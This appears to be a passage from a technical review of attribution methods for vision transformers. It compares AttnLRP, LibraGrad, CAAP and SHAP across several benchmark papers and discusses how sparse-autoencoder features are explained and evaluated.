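| CP-LRP (AliLRP) | 33.2 | 48.0 | 26.2 | 24.9 | 34.4 | 56.3 |
| Gradient-weighted attention | 51.8 | 40.7 | 30.8 | 53.0 | 51.0 | 64.6 |
| Libra FullGrad+ | 62.4 | 71.7 | 50.0 | 59.1 | 61.1 | 71.5 |
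| Random | 29.5 | 21.2 | 18.3 | 19.2 | 28.0 | 29.0 |

AttnLRP clearly beats gradient-weighted attention on EVA2-S and BEiT2-L, but on FlexiViT-L it is barely better than a random order. The results on ViT-B also vary with the images. AttnLRP scores higher than raw attention on ImageNet-Hard, a collection of difficult photographs (70.8 to 65.9), but lower on X-rays (22.8 to 24.8) and pet photographs (30.3 to 37.2). Libra FullGrad+ beats both methods on all three sets of images.

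Libra FullGrad+ scores highly because it both applies the LibraGrad repairs and adds up the attributions from all the layers. On ViT-B, Input×Gradient scores 34.4. The repairs alone raise this to 38.6, and adding the layers alone raises it to 44.2. Doing both raises it to 63.1, a much larger gain than the two separate gains combined. The bias terms that FullGrad+ also includes made almost no difference in the ablation on EVA2-S.

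A related comparison tests whether a late token's score can safely be read as the score of the patch at its position. HiResCAM is Input×Gradient applied to the last layer. With the LibraGrad repairs, it scores 56.7 on ViT-B, while repaired Input×Gradient at the input scores 38.6. Going back to the input did worse in this test, although it should be more accurate in principle because a late token can hold content from anywhere in the image. For class scores on these photographs, a token's position seems to be a usable guide to the patches that matter, and errors that build up on the way back to the input seem to do more harm than the mixing of content between tokens. The order is less consistent on the larger models. HiResCAM leads by 50.6 to 45.1 on average but scores lower on EVA2-S and SigLIP-L.

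### Why the rankings disagree

The choice of curve doesn't explain the conflict. AttnLRP overtakes raw attention when the lowest-scoring tokens are removed first, but it still trails on the gap, and gradient-weighted attention is far ahead on all three measures. AttnLRP also trails both methods when probabilities are recorded instead of accuracy. The average drop in probability on ViT-B is 23.4 for AttnLRP, 27.9 for raw attention and 37.9 for gradient-weighted attention.

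The two papers disagree mainly about the LRP methods. When the other methods are ranked by gap, gradient-weighted attention comes first and Integrated Gradients second in both papers, but rollout and Input×Gradient swap places.

One calculation appears in both papers under different names, which helps to separate the effect of the test from the effect of the LRP rules. In a standard ViT, Libra Input×Gradient gives the same scores as CP-LRP with a negligible ε and the identity rule for activations. Here is how it compares with gradient-weighted attention:

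| | Pixel test, gap | Token test, gap |
|---|---|---|
| CP-LRP with the ε-rule, or Libra Input×Gradient | 2.53 | 18.8 |
| Gradient-weighted attention | 2.60 | 42.2 |

The two are about equal when the test removes pixels, but gradient-weighted attention is more than twice as good when the test removes tokens. The LRP rules are the same in both columns, so the change must come from the test, the trained weights or implementation details. The resolution of the test probably matters most. In the first test, a method that scores pixels can rank 50,176 positions, while an attention map has only 196 different scores. In the second test, every method ranks 196 patches, so the finer detail of a pixel map no longer helps. The advantage for pixels with a value of zero also disappears.

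The rest of the conflict may come from the γ-rule. Mehri and colleagues describe AttnLRP in one sentence and don't state which rule they used in the linear layers. Their results look more like those of the ε-rule. AttnLRP scores 38.5 on ViT-B, almost the same as Libra Input×Gradient's 38.6, although the γ-rule more than doubled CP-LRP's gap in the pixel test. We have no good reason to assume that the γ-rule would raise the gap by the same factor when tokens are removed, but if it did, AttnLRP would go from 17.2 to about 41, just below gradient-weighted attention's 42.2.

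The same numbers could also arise if Mehri and colleagues used the γ-rule but it hardly helped once the scores were pooled into patches. Much of the noise that the γ-rule removes may vary from pixel to pixel, and adding up a patch's 768 signed values cancels some of it even without the rule. The description of their tests doesn't specify how they turned pixel scores into patch scores. Summing absolute values would keep the noise and could produce a different ranking.

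The CP-LRP results suggest that implementation details also affect scores. CP-LRP should score about the same as Libra Input×Gradient on a standard ViT, but it scores 5.3 points lower on ViT-B. DecompX, which makes similar approximations, scores 37.8, close to the expected 38.6. Early versions of CP-LRP lacked a rule for activation functions, which could explain part of the difference. However, removing the corresponding repair from Libra FullGrad+ lowered its score by only 0.1 points on EVA2-S.

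The trained weights are another possible cause. Achtibat and colleagues tuned γ for the ViTs that come with PyTorch and warn that other models may need different values. The choice of γ could matter for FlexiViT-L, where AttnLRP is close to random, but only if Mehri and colleagues used the γ-rule. It wouldn't explain why CP-LRP beats AttnLRP by 15.6 points on DeiT3-H in their results, when Achtibat and colleagues found almost no difference between the two on standard ViTs.

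A fairly small experiment could settle most of this by running AttnLRP with both rules on one set of weights, pooling the scores by signed sum, and applying both the pixel test and the token test. Until someone publishes those four results, the low AttnLRP scores are weak evidence against the version with a tuned γ-rule, and the 6.19 is equally weak evidence that this version ranks patches best.

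### Patching activations instead of masking the image

Both papers use tests that remove part of the input. Izadi, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causal Attribution via Activation Patching* that removing or inserting input patches is a poor way to measure how much a patch matters. Removing one of several patches that show the same evidence changes little. A single patch inserted into a blank image loses the context that gave it its meaning, and the network receives an image unlike its training data.

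Their method, CAAP, changes the activations inside the network instead. For a ViT-Large with 24 layers, it works as follows:

1. Run the network on the photograph and on a blank image, and store the activations of every token in every layer.
2. Start from the blank image's activations. For one patch and its immediate neighbours, substitute the photograph's activations in the first 16 layers.
3. Recompute the class token through all the layers, so that it reads a blank image with one small area of real content. After layer 16, also update the substituted tokens in this new context.
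4. Use the resulting score for the target class as the patch's attribution, and repeat for every patch.

The substituted tokens come from a run on the whole photograph, so they already contain information from other patches. Izadi and colleagues measured how much more patches attend to their own object than to the rest of the image, and found that this difference grows in the early layers and shrinks after the middle ones. Stopping after 16 layers, two thirds of the total, is a compromise meant to capture the exchange within the object and leave out most of the later mixing with the background. Izadi and colleagues include the neighbours because a single token often doesn't carry enough information to affect the prediction.

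For f = x₁·x₂ + x₃ at (2, 3, 1), inserting one input at a time into an input of zeros gives (0, 0, 1), because neither factor has any effect alone. If each input has its own token and the network writes the product into the second token, patching one token at a time, without neighbours, gives (0, 6, 1). This is better because the product now gets credit. But if the network wrote the product into the first token instead, the scores would be (6, 0, 1) for the same function. CAAP therefore fails implementation invariance, and it credits the token where the network stores a result, which may not be the patch the result came from.

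For g = min(1, x₁ + x₂) at (1, 1), either token alone is enough to produce the full output, so CAAP gives (1, 1) if each token still holds its own input, while leave-one-out gives (0, 0). CAAP thus gives redundant patches credit, but its scores sum to 2 for an output of 1. It measures whether a token is sufficient for the class score rather than dividing that score among the patches.

The objection about unfamiliar inputs also partly applies to CAAP. Each substituted activation comes from a real photograph, but no image would produce a small group of these activations surrounded by those of a blank image.

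Izadi and colleagues compared CAAP with ten other methods on four ViT-Large models. The comparison includes Libra IxG+, which is essentially Libra FullGrad+ without the bias terms. Grad-CAM weights a layer's channels by their average gradients. ViT-CX uses token activations as masks, weighting each one by the class score it produces. The table gives the insertion score minus the deletion score in percentage points, so higher is better.

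| Method | ViT-L/16 | CLIP-L/14 | DINOv2-L/14 | DeiT3-L/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAAP | 30.75 | 41.52 | 36.98 | 33.28 |
| ViT-CX | 22.79 | 19.38 | 28.51 | 20.43 |
| Grad-CAM | 21.40 | 26.46 | 26.65 | 30.37 |
| Libra IxG+ | 19.22 | 30.97 | 14.18 | 35.77 |
| RISE | 16.30 | 23.26 | 18.45 | 12.77 |
| LRP relevance × gradient (Chefer and colleagues, 2020 version) | 14.77 | 22.15 | 10.59 | 29.12 |
| MDA | 5.10 | 23.74 | 27.75 | 7.02 |
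| IxG+, without repairs | −5.54 | 8.69 | 5.33 | 12.92 |
| Rollout | −11.58 | 4.82 | 10.86 | −5.54 |

CAAP leads on three models by 8 to 11 points, but Libra IxG+ leads on DeiT3-L by 2.49. CAAP has the best deletion score on that model (31.56, where lower is better), but its insertion score is well below Libra IxG+'s (64.84 versus 69.49). Part of CAAP's lead on the other models comes from deletion. On CLIP-L, its insertion score is nearly the same as RISE's (75.88 versus 75.83), but its deletion score is much lower (34.35 versus 52.57).

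Izadi and colleagues argue for CAAP by criticising input masking, then use input masking to show that CAAP is better. This is partly defensible, because their criticism mostly concerns masking one patch at a time, and the tests remove many patches cumulatively. But the tests still show the model unfamiliar images. The deletion test also fills patches with a constant value, while the insertion test uses a blurred photograph. A random order therefore wouldn't score zero on the difference between the two tests' scores, and the table doesn't include a random order for comparison.

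This comparison doesn't resolve the dispute over LRP. It has no results for AttnLRP, Integrated Gradients or KernelSHAP. It adds to the evidence for the LibraGrad repairs, which improve IxG+ by 9 to 25 points on all four models. However, two of the researchers behind CAAP, Faridoun Mehri and Mahdieh Soleymani Baghshah, also wrote the LibraGrad paper.

MDA's insertion score on ViT-L/16 ranks ninth of eleven here, which is surprising because MDA had by far the best insertion score in the comparison by Walker and colleagues. Both papers start insertion from a blurred image, but the models differ, and the blur, target class or search settings may differ too. A method that optimises a test shouldn't do this badly on nearly the same test, so MDA's scores here probably reflect the set-up more than the method.

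### Looking past the authors' own methods

Each of the three comparisons comes from researchers who propose one of the methods in the table, and that method or a variant of it does best overall. Researchers usually know how to tune their own method and may run the others with default settings, so their results for methods in which they have no stake deserve more weight.

By this standard, the best-supported finding is that weighting attention by the gradient improves on plain rollout. Achtibat and colleagues and Mehri and colleagues both find this on ViT-B, and neither group invented either method. Mehri and colleagues also find it on five of six larger models; on the sixth, EVA2-S, rollout leads by 0.4 points. In the table by Izadi and colleagues, the 2020 version, which combines gradients with LRP relevances, beats rollout on three models and roughly ties on the fourth. Gradient-weighted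 attention also beats Integrated Gradients on every model that the first two papers share between them, although neither paper used more than 50 steps for Integrated Gradients.

There is less evidence on LRP. You et al., who compared existing methods without proposing one, found that on film reviews CP-LRP and AttnLRP both had much larger deletion gaps than Integrated Gradients and rollout. This agrees with the order that Achtibat et al. report. But You et al. tested BERT, a text model, and their comparison did not involve the γ-rule, which matters a lot for ViTs.

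The most independent support for LibraGrad comes from FunnyBirds, a set of artificial bird images that other researchers designed for evaluating attributions. FunnyBirds has its own measures, so Mehri and colleagues didn't choose how to score the maps. On ViT-B, the repairs improved FullGrad+ on six of seven measures. Four of those six started between 44.5 and 61.0 and rose above 90, while the seventh measure stayed at 99.7. The experiment compares FullGrad+ only with its repaired version, so it supports the repairs but doesn't show how Libra FullGrad+ compares with LRP or attention-based methods.

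KernelSHAP's position is uncertain because two of the three papers leave it out. Mehri and colleagues exclude all masking methods, arguing that these methods in effect optimise the removal test, which then stops being a good measure. This concern is reasonable for a method like MDA but less convincing for KernelSHAP, which fits scores to random subsets and doesn't search for a good removal order. Their table also includes AttnLRP, even though tuning its γ with removal tests raises the same concern. Including KernelSHAP would also have shown how much accuracy a user loses by choosing a faster method.

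### What each explanation costs

The next table shows how many runs are needed to explain one target in an image with 196 patches. Forward and backward runs take different amounts of time, so the counts are only a rough guide to speed.

| Method | Runs | What has to stay in memory |
|---|---|---|
| Raw attention, rollout | 1 forward | Attention weights |
| Input×Gradient, LibraGrad methods, LRP, gradient-weighted attention | 1 forward, 1 backward | Activations of all layers |
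| Integrated Gradients | 20 to 50 forward and backward | The same, if the steps run one after another |
| CAAP, parallel version | About 2 forward | Keys and values for the photograph and the blank image |
| Leave-one-out | 197 forward | Activations of the current layer |
| KernelSHAP, as in the pixel test | 2,000 forward | Activations of the current layer |

Gradient methods and LRP need more memory than masking because the backward pass uses activations from the forward pass. Checkpointing reduces this memory by storing the activations of only some layers and recomputing the rest when the backward pass reaches them. This requires a second forward pass, but memory then grows with the square root of the number of layers. For a 24-layer model, checkpointing stores the activations of roughly 5 layers instead of 24.

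Memory is a bigger problem for large language models than for a ViT. Using four 40-gigabyte graphics cards, Achtibat and colleagues could explain the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 on a text of 4,096 tokens with masking methods, but LRP ran out of memory even with checkpointing. A ViT with 197 tokens is far from this limit, so the choice of method will usually depend on speed.

Some methods also don't work with faster software. Achtibat and colleagues couldn't use FlashAttention, which saves memory by never storing the full matrix of attention weights, because rollout, AtMan and their version of LRP need that matrix. CP-LRP and the LibraGrad repairs can avoid the problem by blocking the gradient at the queries and keys, which has the same effect as holding the attention weights constant but doesn't require access to them.

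CAAP would need one forward run per patch if it followed the four steps literally. Izadi and colleagues instead give each patch its own class token and run all 196 together. An attention mask lets each class token attend to the photograph's activations for its own patch and the neighbouring patches, and to the blank image's activations everywhere else. The class tokens can't attend to one another. An ordinary image has about as many tokens, so this second run should take about as long as the first. The blank image needs only one run for a whole dataset.

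They state that the parallel version gives exactly the same scores as patching one patch at a time. This is clear for the first 16 layers, where all the patch activations come from storage. In the later layers, step 3 also updates the substituted tokens, and the result differs for every patch, but they mention updating only the class tokens in the parallel version. To get identical scores, the program would also have to carry separate copies of the substituted tokens through the last third of the network, which would take more computation than the two runs suggest.

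The number of runs for LRP with the γ-rule doesn't include the search for a good γ. The search adds relatively little computation when explaining one model's outputs on a million images. For ten images and a new model, KernelSHAP with a few thousand subsets may take less computation than LRP and its search combined, and a LibraGrad method needs no search.

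## Attributing internal activations instead of class scores

The attribution methods used to explain a class score can also explain the activation of a hidden unit in a middle layer. Researchers do this to find out what the unit detects. Unlike a class score, which has one value per image, a hidden unit has one at every token, so we first have to choose which value to explain.

### Choosing a token

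CLIP ViT-L/14, the image network in the main study below, cuts a 224×224-pixel image into 16 rows of 16 patches. The class token brings the total to 257 tokens, so every unit has 257 activations per image. Researchers usually explain the largest one, but a small change to the image can move the maximum to another token, where the activation may have a different cause. We could instead explain the sum of the activations over all tokens. For gradients and LRP this takes only one backward pass, because starting from all the tokens at once gives the sum of their separate attribution maps.

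To explain the activation at token t, we start the backward pass with a derivative of 1 for the unit at that token and 0 for everything else. LRP instead starts with the activation itself as the relevance. The layers above the unit don't affect the result. Directly below the unit, all the attribution is on token t, and it can reach other patches only through earlier attention steps. Raw attention and rollout are not very useful here because they give the same map for every unit at the same token.

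Masking methods become more competitive when there are many targets. One forward pass on a masked image gives the activation of every unit at every token, so the 257 passes of leave-one-out serve all the targets in that image. Gradients and LRP need a separate backward pass for each target. If a backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, leave-one-out takes less computation in total for more than about 130 activations in the same image.

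### Sparse autoencoder features

A single unit in a ViT often responds to several unrelated things. Many researchers therefore explain the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead. For a token vector h, the SAE computes

z = ReLU(W_e(h − b_d))

ĥ = W_d z − b_h

The encoder W_e turns h into a much longer list of feature activations z, and the decoder W_d tries to rebuild h from them. Training minimises

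‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction. The second penalises the total activation, which pushes most features to exactly zero at most tokens.

If w_k is row k of the encoder, feature k has the activation

z_k = max(0, w_k·h − θ_k), with θ_k = w_k·b_d

so θ_k acts as a threshold. When the feature is on, its derivative with respect to h is simply w_k, and the backward pass continues from there into the ViT. Some SAEs keep only a fixed number of the largest activations and set the rest to zero. In these, a feature can switch off because other features have grown, and its own gradient gives no sign that this is about to happen.

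### What a zero does to the scores

We can turn f = x₁·x₂ + x₃ into a hidden unit by giving it a threshold of 4:

h = max(0, x₁·x₂ + x₃ − 4)

At (2, 3, 1) the sum is 7, so the unit's activation is 3. With a zero baseline, the methods give these scores:

| Method | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 3 | 3 | 1 | 7 |
| Input×Gradient | 6 | 6 | 1 | 13 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.37 | 1.37 | 0.26 | 3 |
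| Shapley value | 1.33 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 3 |
| LRP with the equal split | 3 | 3 | 1 | 7, with −4 for the threshold |

The LRP scores add up to more than the activation because the threshold is assigned a negative share. Integrated Gradients gives the right total, but it uses only the last quarter of the path, since the unit stays off until α reaches 0.74. Of 50 steps, about 37 have a gradient of zero. A feature that barely exceeds its threshold needs even more steps.

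When the unit is off, the gradient is zero for every patch, and LRP has no relevance to pass back. At (2, 1, 1), for example, x₁·x₂ + x₃ is 3, one short of the threshold, yet the map is blank. We can still explain the value before the ReLU, which shows how close the unit came to firing and why. Masking can also identify a patch that keeps a unit off. At (2, 3), the output and gradient of max(0, x₁ − x₂) are both 0, but removing x₂ raises the output to 2, so leave-one-out gives x₂ a score of −2.

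The threshold also makes the insertion test less informative. Restoring the inputs of h in the order x₁, x₂, x₃ gives 0, 0, 2 and 3. The orders x₁, x₃, x₂ and x₃, x₁, x₂ both give 0, 0, 0 and 3, so they get the same score even though their values before the ReLU differ. For a feature with a high threshold, the area under the curve mostly depends on when the inserted patches first turn it on.

### Causal Feature Explanation

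Researchers usually label an SAE feature by looking at the patches where it fires most strongly. Han and colleagues argue that this shows where the feature is active but not what made it active. Their method, Causal Feature Explanation (CaFE), takes the activation as the target and attributes it to the input patches. For feature k and image I, they call the resulting map the effective receptive field:

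ERF_k(I) = {(p, A(p | z_k, I)) : p ∈ I}

A(p | z_k, I) is the score of patch p. Any attribution method can compute it, but Han and colleagues mainly use AttnLRP, which divides the relevance of each product in the attention step equally between its factors. They propagate relevance from the feature back through the SAE's encoder and then the ViT.

The SAEs, one for each layer of CLIP ViT-L/14, were trained on 500 million patches from ImageNet. They are Matryoshka SAEs, in which the first features must also reconstruct the token without the later ones.

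The attribution map can change how we label a feature. According to Han and colleagues, the "Despair" feature from the first section fires on bare floor, but only when the image contains both spilled pills and a frowning face. They also describe a "roaring face" feature that looks like an open-mouth detector but also requires the eyes and nose.

Insertion tests of the maps, with the feature's activation as the target, compared AttnLRP, Integrated Gradients, KernelSHAP and plain gradients with the usual ranking by activation. AttnLRP did best, and attribution beat the activation ranking by a wide margin. Attribution helped slightly even for features that activate close to the part of the input that triggers them.

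They then checked the first 100 features in each layer by hand and marked those whose strongest patches didn't match their effective receptive field. These features were rare before layer 9, and all of them fired only at the class token, which has no location in the image. Their share rose sharply in later layers and peaked at about 14% in layer 22.

*From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (Kim, Han and Kwak, 2026) gives more examples from the same network. One feature in layer 22 fires at seemingly arbitrary tokens, but its attribution maps highlight three round objects in one image, two dogs and a person in another, and the digit 3 printed on a ball in a third. The paper labels this feature "Three". A class-token feature labelled "Green Image" draws on green areas across the whole scene. This feature can't be labelled from patches because it has no strongest patch.

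### How strong the evidence is

The insertion results appear only as curves and areas in a plot, so the size of AttnLRP's lead is hard to judge. Kim and colleagues describe Integrated Gradients as close behind. Han and colleagues don't state how many steps Integrated Gradients used or how many subsets KernelSHAP sampled. With 256 patches, KernelSHAP scores would be very noisy if it sampled few subsets, and Integrated Gradients needs more steps than usual because of the threshold. The order of the methods could change with more steps and subsets.

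The activation ranking is also a weak baseline in this test. An SAE feature is exactly zero at most tokens, so if it fires at 5 of 256 patches, the activation ranking orders those 5 and leaves the other 251 tied, while an attribution map ranks all 256. A simple improvement would be to rank the tied patches by their distance from the patch with the highest activation, which would also show how much of the gap between the two methods comes from the ties.

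AttnLRP gives a relevance for every entry of a patch's token, and Kim and colleagues combine these into one patch score by taking the length of the vector, which discards the signs. A patch with entries of +3 and −3 gets a score of 4.2, although its net relevance is zero. A patch that suppresses the feature can therefore rank as highly as one that causes it. AttnLRP still did best, which suggests that suppressing patches were not a major problem in this test, but the maps can't show which patches suppress a feature.

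The 14% figure is rough. It comes from the first 100 features, which may not be typical because the first features in a Matryoshka SAE tend to be the most general. Even if they were a random sample, the share for the whole layer could plausibly be from 8% to 22%. People also made the judgements by eye, which Han and colleagues acknowledge is subjective.

The share of non-local features plausibly rises with depth because tokens mix more, but attribution errors could also cause the rise, and this measurement can't separate the two. A feature counts as non-local when its activation and attribution don't match, so an error in the attribution can also give a feature this label. Such errors can build up as relevance passes through more layers. It would help to test each feature marked as non-local separately, inserting the patches near its strongest activation and those with the highest attribution.

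All the evidence comes from one CLIP model, so we don't know whether the same share of features would be non-local in a ViT trained on labels. The evidence also comes only from insertion tests. Han and colleagues state in their abstract that their maps are better at both recovering and suppressing activations, but they report no deletion test. Insertion shows that the top patches are enough to activate a feature, but not that they are necessary, since other patches might also activate it.

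### What would justify the word "causal"

An insertion test intervenes on the image, so it provides some causal evidence about the ranking as a whole, but it doesn't establish the cause of any particular activation. The 2026 paper replaces "Causal" in the method's name with "Concept-Anchored" and calls the insertion test a proxy for "attributional sufficiency", which fits the evidence better.

For "Despair", a direct test would compare four versions of the photograph, recording the feature at the original token each time:

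| | Frowning face present | Frowning face removed |
|---|---|---|
| Pills present | Original activation | Near zero, if the feature needs the face |
| Pills removed | Near zero, if the feature needs the pills | Near zero |

If removing the face hardly changes the activation, the pills alone are enough to activate the feature and its description is wrong. If the activation drops, a map that highlights only the pills is incomplete, which can happen when the method holds the attention weights constant. As a control, we would also remove an equal area of wall or floor, and repeat the test with several ways of filling the removed regions. Pasting pills into new photographs of frowning faces would be a stronger test, because it would show whether the explanation predicts activations in images that weren't used to write it.

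Even a correct map doesn't show what the feature responds to within a patch. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) show in *From Activation to Intervention* that two features can fire on almost the same images and regions while one represents the presence of a pattern and the other its density. To tell such features apart, they change a feature's activation in the patch tokens, run the rest of the network and use a separately trained decoder to turn the changed tokens back into an image. The change in the image shows what the feature represents.

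The class token can't be decoded in this way, so for a class-token feature they use attribution to find patch features that influence it:

1. Backpropagate from the class-token feature to the patch tokens one layer earlier.
2. Keep the smallest set of patches that accounts for 80% of the total gradient size.
3. Score each patch feature by its activation times the target's sensitivity to it, adding up the absolute values over those patches.
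4. Change the tokens along a combination of the highest-scoring features' directions and decode the result.

Here the class-token feature is the target and the patch features are the inputs. The experiment uses the gradient only to choose which patch features to change, then changes them.

Gu and colleagues tested the decoded images on 1,000 patch features per dataset. A language model saw an explanation of a feature and had to say which of two new images activated it more, so guessing would score 50%. These are the results for features of the vision model DINOv3, in percent:

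| Explanation shown | NABirds (bird species) | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Images with high activation | 66.3 | 74.7 |
| The same, with decoded changes | 68.2 | 71.4 |
| Images with high and low activation | 73.0 | 76.9 |
| The same, with decoded changes | 74.8 | 76.2 |

The decoded changes helped by about two points on birds, where many features differ only in fine details, but slightly hurt on ImageNet. Adding photographs with low activation helped more on both. A label based only on where a feature fires, or only on which patches cause it to fire, would probably improve if its author also looked at similar images in which the feature doesn't fire.

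### Features as inputs to a later result

Other studies examine which features contributed to a later result, instead of what caused a feature to fire. The features are then the inputs that receive attribution scores, and the target is usually the class score.

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) does this for all the layers of three ViTs. It replaces the tokens between layers with SAE features, averages each feature over the tokens, and scores the influence of an earlier feature u on the target m through a later feature d:

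I(u → d) = (∂m/∂d) · (∂d/∂u) · (u − u′)

where u′ is the feature's median activation over the dataset. This is Input×Gradient with the median as the baseline. Starting at the last layer, the method keeps the features that matter most for the class, then the features one layer down that most influence those, and so on. The selected features form what the field calls a circuit.

Ordinary gradients worked poorly, so the researchers applied the LibraGrad repairs, which hold parts of the backward pass constant. They had to add a repair for the SAE itself, because it divides each token by its spread before encoding it and multiplies by the spread afterwards. This distorts the gradient as LayerNorm does, so the added repair holds the spread constant. Anyone who explains a feature of such an SAE will meet the same problem at the first step of the backward pass.

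They tested the circuits on 1,500 ImageNet photographs by setting all features outside the circuit to their medians and measuring how much of the class score remained. The table shows the percentage that remained, averaged over circuits of different sizes.

| How the features were chosen | ViT | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 30.2 | 27.5 | 27.0 |
| By total influence on the class score | 64.9 | 58.9 | 50.7 |
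| By influence through features already chosen | 74.2 | 64.1 | 52.2 |
| The same, with repaired gradients | 94.1 | 85.1 | 82.3 |

The repairs add between 20 and 30 points on all three models, which supports LibraGrad on a task Mehri and colleagues didn't design it for. The test changes features, so its results don't depend on how missing patches are filled. But it has a similar weakness, because no image may produce a combination of a few active features with all the others at their medians.

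The formula also works with a feature as the target, if m is that feature's activation. As an illustration, the researchers traced a detector for upper curves in the ViT back to simpler curve and line detectors, and those to colour contrasts. They also measured effects on internal targets by switching off the chosen features in one layer and recording how far the chosen features in later layers fell. In the ViT, the average drop was 54.5% with repaired gradients, 48.6% without the repairs and 35.6% for random circuits. The repairs help much less with predicting effects on other features than with preserving the class score. A competing method designed to find direct effects between layers did slightly better on this measure, at 57.2%.

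The study's clearest causal evidence comes from editing the network. The researchers found a graffiti feature in the circuit for "freight car". They switched off one such misleading feature in each of seven classes and tested whether the network could tell real members of the class from images that contained only the misleading cue. The score on this test, where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.854 to 0.904, while ordinary accuracy fell from 0.849 to 0.848.

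Averaging over tokens simplifies these circuits, but it discards the locations that the effective receptive field is meant to explain. For example, it would hide the distance between the floor and the pills in the "Despair" photograph.

Kim and colleagues also scored how much one internal concept influences another in ResNet-50, a convolutional network. Over 100 images, they removed and restored concepts in an earlier layer and measured how well the later layer still matched the target concept. Integrated Gradients did best on both removal and restoration. A zero baseline is more natural here than for pixels, since zero means that the concept is absent, whereas a black pixel is still part of a picture. The ranking is also weak evidence about ViTs, because ResNet-50 has neither attention nor LayerNorm.

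### SAE features inside an attention map

Šula (2026), in *Faithful Attention Attribution in Vision Transformers for Chest X-Ray Interpretation*, a master's thesis at TU Wien, uses SAE features to improve a patch map for the class score. It starts from gradient-weighted attention, the 2021 method of Chefer and colleagues. For each patch token with SAE activations fₖ, it computes

s = Σₖ fₖ · (Dᵀg)ₖ

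where g is the gradient of the class score with respect to the token and D is the SAE's decoder. A feature adds to s if it is active and pushes the class score up. The method compares s with the median over all patches and turns the result into a factor between 0.1 and 10, which multiplies the attention paid to that patch.

Šula tested this on chest X-rays, endoscopy images and ImageNet. SaCo, which compares the effects of removing separate groups of patches, improved by 10.5 to 34.8% over the original method. Faithfulness Correlation, which compares the total score of random sets of 20 patches with the effect of replacing them, improved by 9.7 to 43.0%. The gain in an ordinary deletion test was smaller, at 1.8 to 10.8%, and no measure got worse on any dataset.

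It is less clear that the gains come from the features. The sum can be rewritten as

s = g · (Df) = g · (x̂ − b)

where x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction of the token and b is the decoder's bias. The SAEs reconstruct the tokens well, explaining 89 to 99% of their variance, so s is nearly Input×Gradient for the token, apart from the bias. Once we add up the features, it no longer matters how the SAE divided the token among them.

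Šula's controls don't distinguish between the two explanations. One uses only the activations, another only the gradients, and a third shuffles the decoder's columns so that each feature gets the wrong direction. Shuffling also turns Df into a vector unrelated to the token, so it would ruin the score even if the meanings of the features were irrelevant. Multiplying the token by its gradient directly, without an SAE, would separate the two explanations. If that works equally well, the method is a useful combination of attention and Input×Gradient that doesn't require training SAEs.

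### When attribution finds the features that changed

Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, compared the attributions of SAE features with the effects of changing those features. They studied text, using film reviews and an SAE with 32,768 features on layer 7 of GPT-2 Small. They trained a small classifier to predict sentiment from the features, then attributed its output to them. To measure a feature's effect, they changed its activation and recorded how GPT-2's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" shifted.

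Across 116 features, the sizes of the SHAP scores and the measured effects had a correlation of 0.26 for a linear classifier and 0.28 for a small neural network. The signs of the scores didn't predict the direction of the effects. For the neural network, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and Input×Gradient had correlations of 0.42 to 0.80 with one another, so they agreed with each other much better than with the measured effects. Agreement between several heatmaps is therefore weak evidence that they are right.

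Part of the gap may be because the scores explain the added classifier, while the effects are on GPT-2's own output. A feature can matter to one and not the other, so even perfect scores for the classifier could correlate weakly with the effects. Xie and Al-Moubayed chose this set-up deliberately because they wanted to learn about the language model.

They also built 200 pairs of sentences with a known change. In half the pairs they added a short clause containing a sentiment word, and in the other half they deleted the only sentiment word. They then checked whether the attribution scores picked out the features whose activations had changed. They measured the chance that a changed feature scores higher than a randomly chosen other feature, so guessing gives 0.5.

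| Edit | SHAP finds the changed features | Correlation with the features' measured effects |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment word added | 0.792 | 0.536 |
| Sentiment word deleted | 0.520 | 0.254 |

Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that deleting a word spreads small changes over many features, each too small to detect. Another possible explanation is that the deletion sets the relevant SAE features to zero. If a word turned a feature on, deleting the word turns it off, so there is little to attribute in the edited sentence and switching the feature off has no effect. Scoring the original sentence, where the feature is still on, would test this explanation.

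Zeros also affected another of their results. For the linear classifier, SHAP scores for a single sentence predicted the size of the effects much better than average scores over many sentences, with correlations of 0.41 and −0.27. This advantage disappeared when they compared only features that were active in the sentence, where the correlations were 0.20 for single-sentence scores and 0.29 for averages. The single-sentence scores had mostly reflected which features were active, which can be read from the activations without an attribution method.
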